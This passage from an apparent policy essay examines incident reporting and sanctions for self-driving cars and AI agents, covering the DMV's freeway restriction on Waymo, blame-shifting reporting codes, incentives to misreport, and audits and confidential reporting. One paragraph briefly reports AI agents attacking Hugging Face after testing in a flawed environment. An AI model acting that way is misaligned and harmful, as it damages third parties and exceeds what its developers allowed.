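| Time to request a hearing after an immediate order | 60 days | 5 days |
| Deadline for that hearing | None stated | 21 days after the request |

Asking for a hearing doesn't pause an immediate order against a deployed fleet. To have a restriction lifted, the manufacturer must send data describing how it fixed the problem.

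The rules list sanctions of increasing severity but don't specify which offenses lead to which sanction. For a deployment permit, the same ten grounds can lead to a restriction, a suspension or a revocation after 30 days' notice. One ground is an "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, points out that the rules don't define this term. This lets the department fit the sanction to the case, but companies can't easily predict which sanction a given failure will bring.

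"Imminent hazard" is defined as an operating condition with "a substantial likelihood" that a severe injury may occur, or that an existing one may get worse, unless the DMV acts before an investigation can be completed. The DMV can therefore act without knowing the root cause or waiting for someone to be hurt.

Two of the other grounds for immediate action affect how companies classify events. The DMV can act at once if a manufacturer has misrepresented information about the safety of its driving system. This is a strong deterrent. Cruise lost its driverless permits partly because it gave an incomplete account of a crash. The DMV can also immediately suspend cars whose driving system is under an open federal recall. This protects the public from a known defect, but it gives companies a reason to call a repair a routine update instead of a recall. Federal law limits this by requiring manufacturers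 to report safety defects they identify.

### The bar on Waymo's freeway driving

On November 11, 2026, the DMV used the imminent hazard test to restrict both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Three of the company's cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. The next day, an officer swerved in front of a Waymo car on Interstate 280 to keep it from passing the highway patrol (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

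The DMV based its finding on "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Similar incidents had occurred on May 18. Waymo paused freeway rides that month and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in closed work zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway service in late July. The DMV said the November incidents came after those restrictions and corrective actions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

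The finding therefore depended on how the events were grouped. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is fair if each closure is a separate problem with its own signs and barriers. But if they all belong to one category, "entered an active work zone", the November incidents suggest that the first repair did not work. The DMV's grouping seems better for this purpose, because a worker in a closed lane faces the same danger whatever confused the car.

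Waymo also pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. That is weak evidence of safety. If 16 incursions had all ended without injury, the chance of an injury in each could still be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence and assuming the incursions are independent. Waymo's overall record is more impressive, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by its own calculation. But that average can be good even if the cars handle a rare situation badly, and the DMV did not restrict the company's service on ordinary streets.

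The legal basis looks sound, except for one possible gap. Two sections of the rules allow an immediate restriction on a deployment permit for an imminent hazard. One refers to deployment, but the other refers, apparently by mistake, to a hazard from "autonomous vehicle testing", wording that might not cover a paid service. The testing permit has its own provisions.

According to Potter, the bar was still in force on November 18 and the DMV had given no date for a decision. Waymo had also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places it offered them, but was still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. To resume driverless service in California, it must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle.

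Restarting therefore requires much more knowledge than stopping did. The DMV could act on where the cars went, but Waymo has to show that it found and fixed the reason they went there. Waymo has already reported one repair that failed, so it will probably need better evidence than a second software update.

California's routine forms for deployed cars would not have recorded the incursion on Route 101 if the cars neither got stuck nor hit anything. The DMV can learn of such incidents in other ways. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance for an alleged traffic violation. The company must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. The DMV can also demand information after a credible report from the public or on a public platform, and a video of the Interstate 280 incident had circulated widely.

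The notices carry no fine. Koopman, the engineer cited earlier on rare driving situations, told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations*) that a fine of a few hundred dollars would matter little to a large company, and that keeping count of violations might be enough to motivate it. The freeway case supports this, since the DMV's finding relied on a record of repeated events.

### Who gets the blame

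After an accident, a code can shift responsibility from the company that designed a system to the person using it. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". An operator with limited control absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the plane. The pilots received much of the blame, although years of reliable automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

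The code "driver-initiated" can misplace blame. If a supervised car drifts toward a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel half a second before impact, the log will correctly record that the driver ended the automated mode. A reader who takes this as the cause of the crash will blame the driver for a mistake the software had already made. Most of the codes from the UN's recorder for automated lane keeping are about the driver, so a summary of them could easily give the same impression about a whole fleet.

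One reply is that courts and investigators look beyond the label. In August 2025 a jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal 2019 crash, although the driver had been pressing the accelerator and overriding the car's cruise control. A code such as "driver accelerated" would have been accurate, but it would not have determined how the jury divided the blame.

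Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 supports both sides. An Uber test car hit her while its safety operator was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause but also criticized Uber. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Investigators are less likely to stop at the last human mistake if they use a scheme that also covers earlier ones. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes one from aviation that classifies causes at four levels. The Safety Board's findings on Tempe fit this scheme well.

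| Level | Finding in Tempe |
|---|---|
| Unsafe act | The operator was looking at a phone |
| Precondition | Uber had no adequate measures against inattention during long, uneventful drives |
| Supervision | Uber did not oversee its operators effectively |
| Organization | Uber's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate |

A form with a single field for cause would probably contain only the first row. That row is still true, and operators can be at fault under Elish's argument, which requires only that people also notice the other three rows.

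For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues propose three kinds of cause. System factors are choices in training and design, contextual factors include the agent's task and tools, and cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes in understanding or deciding. Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain, so a code such as "agent misread the instruction", like "human error", names only the final step and may leave out why the agent had permission to do so much damage.

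Blaming the machine can also protect a company. Many news reports described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as "rogue", which suggests that nobody intended the attack or could have foreseen it. The California Attorney General rejects this description and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. A court may disagree, but asking what OpenAI knew is more useful than asking whether the agents were rogue.

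The reply about courts is strongest for fatal crashes and famous hacks. Routine stops, such as a car blocking a lane for ten minutes, don't go to trial, and people outside the company often see only the code. A misleading code can therefore distort the statistics for years without anyone challenging it.

### Whether reporters adapt their codes

Companies and operators have an incentive to prefer codes with milder consequences. The clearest evidence that people act on such incentives comes from hospitals. In 1988 the US government changed what Medicare, its health insurance program for older people, paid for certain diagnosis codes. The economist Leemore Dafny found in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005) that hospitals moved patients into the codes whose payments had risen most. The shift was mostly a change in coding, because the patients had not become correspondingly sicker.

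There is much less evidence of self-serving coding for automated systems. The gaps in California's disengagement reports, the nuclear industry's worry about hesitant operators and Cruise's incomplete account of its crash are all consistent with it, but none proves it. It is reasonable to expect some, but nobody has measured how much there is.

Regulators could look for skewed reporting near the thresholds. If companies were lowering their damage estimates to stay under NHTSA's $1,000 limit, for example, suspiciously many crashes would fall just below it. Crash reports alone wouldn't show this, because companies don't report crashes below the limit. Regulators would have to compare the companies' estimates with repair bills or insurance claims.

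The size of the penalty also affects whether developers report honestly. Suppose an honest report would delay a product and cost its developer $10 million. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would not outweigh that loss, even if the state were certain to discover a false report. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation would give the developer further reasons not to hide an incident. California's power to take a whole fleet off the road is a stronger deterrent, but it also means a company has more to lose from an honest report.

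### Audits, stored data and protected reports

An audit can test the codes without relying on the company's choice of category. When the California DMV requests information about an incident, it can define the type of incident itself and ask the manufacturer to identify "all incidents of the type described". If it asks for every entry into a closed lane, the company can't leave out those it coded as map errors.

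Such requests follow a known problem, but random checks would also find problems that nobody has complained about. If 5% of a company's unreported takeovers should have been reported, a random sample of 60 unreported takeovers would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The auditor would need to see the recordings, since the company's written summaries might repeat the mistake.

California requires each self-driving car to have a separate device that stores at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, in a format that nobody can alter. The company must keep the data for three years. Investigators can use it to check who was driving and what the car had detected. The DMV can also ask for up to 30 seconds of data about system failures in test cars, but the duty to store data covers only collisions, so the sensor data from a near miss may be gone before anyone asks for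 it.

Investigators need different records for AI agents. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give investigators access on request. The logs could include the user's prompts and the agent's written reasoning. Public incident databases rarely have this material, because reporting is voluntary and the records may contain private information. Sharing it with investigators under confidentiality rules is a sensible compromise, although outsiders would then have to trust the investigators' conclusions.

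A third approach separates reports meant for learning from those that lead to punishment. In US aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976, and removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally won't penalize an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

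SB 53 partly follows this approach. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services rather than to the attorney general, who enforces the law. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the office publishes only an anonymized annual summary. But the law makes no promise like the one made to pilots, and its narrow definition of an incident excludes most near misses, which are the most useful events to learn from.

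Under California's self-driving car rules, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) both receives the reports and imposes the sanctions, so a company's candid description of a system failure could become evidence against it. Sending near-miss reports to an independent body, with limited immunity for those who report, might produce franker accounts. The DMV would still need its mandatory counts to compare companies, because a company that encouraged its staff to report near misses would look worse than one that didn't.
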